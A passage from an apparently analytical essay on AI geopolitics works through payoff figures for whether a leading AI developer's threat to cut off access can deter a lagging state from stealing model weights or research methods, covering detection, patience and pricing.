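| It expects to need access for two more years | 34 | No chance is high enough |
| It always needs access, but *d* is 0.5 | 20 | No chance is high enough |
| A free model could replace three quarters of the value of access | 45 | 100% |
| The leader wrongly cuts off an honest customer one year in ten | 85 | 53% |

The promise becomes less reliable as the laggard's own research progresses. If the leader can detect half of all thefts, the penalty no longer deters theft once the laggard is about six years from independence. The leader might respond by improving its models so quickly that the laggard always needs access, but that would keep the laggard dependent, the outcome the laggard originally feared.

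Detection has to include identifying the thief. A leader that learns its weights were stolen but suspects five countries can't confidently punish any one of them. Punishing on weak evidence also weakens the incentive to be honest, as the last row shows, because a laggard that may lose access anyway gains less from honesty. Coe and Vaynman avoid this difficulty by assuming that monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false accusation.

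Theft of research methods is harder to deter because the laggard can keep using them after it loses access. Suppose the laggard again pays 15 for the theft and, starting next year, the methods add 5 a year to the 20 it gets from access. If the leader cuts off access, the laggard can still use the methods to earn 15 a year. For the laggard, honesty is worth 180, undetected theft 210 and detected theft 120, so the leader needs at least a one-third chance of detecting theft to deter it. If the methods let the laggard earn 22 a year without access, even detected theft is worth 183, so the laggard will steal even if it is certain to lose access.

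Patience also makes a laggard less likely to steal the weights, because it would gain their value at once and face the penalty later. But stealing the methods takes resources now and brings benefits for years, so only a patient laggard will do it. At *d* = 0.5, the laggard in this example wouldn't steal the methods even if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. A government with a long horizon might therefore honour a promise not to copy weights while it continued to spy on research. An agreement to pause AI development would weaken this distinction, since a stolen model would stay useful longer if nobody released a better one.

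The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat to cut off access. It would lose a paying customer's revenue and wouldn't recover the stolen file, so it may prefer to accept an apology. It has more reason to be strict if other laggards are watching. If there are several leaders, they would all have to refuse to supply the thief, including the weaker ones that are keenest to sell.

The price of access matters for the same reason. If the leader raised its fee by 15 a year, the laggard would gain only 5 from access, and the leader would again need to detect every theft of its weights. A leader that relies on the threat of cutting off access to deter theft therefore has to leave the laggard much of the benefit, even after the laggard has become dependent enough to pay more.
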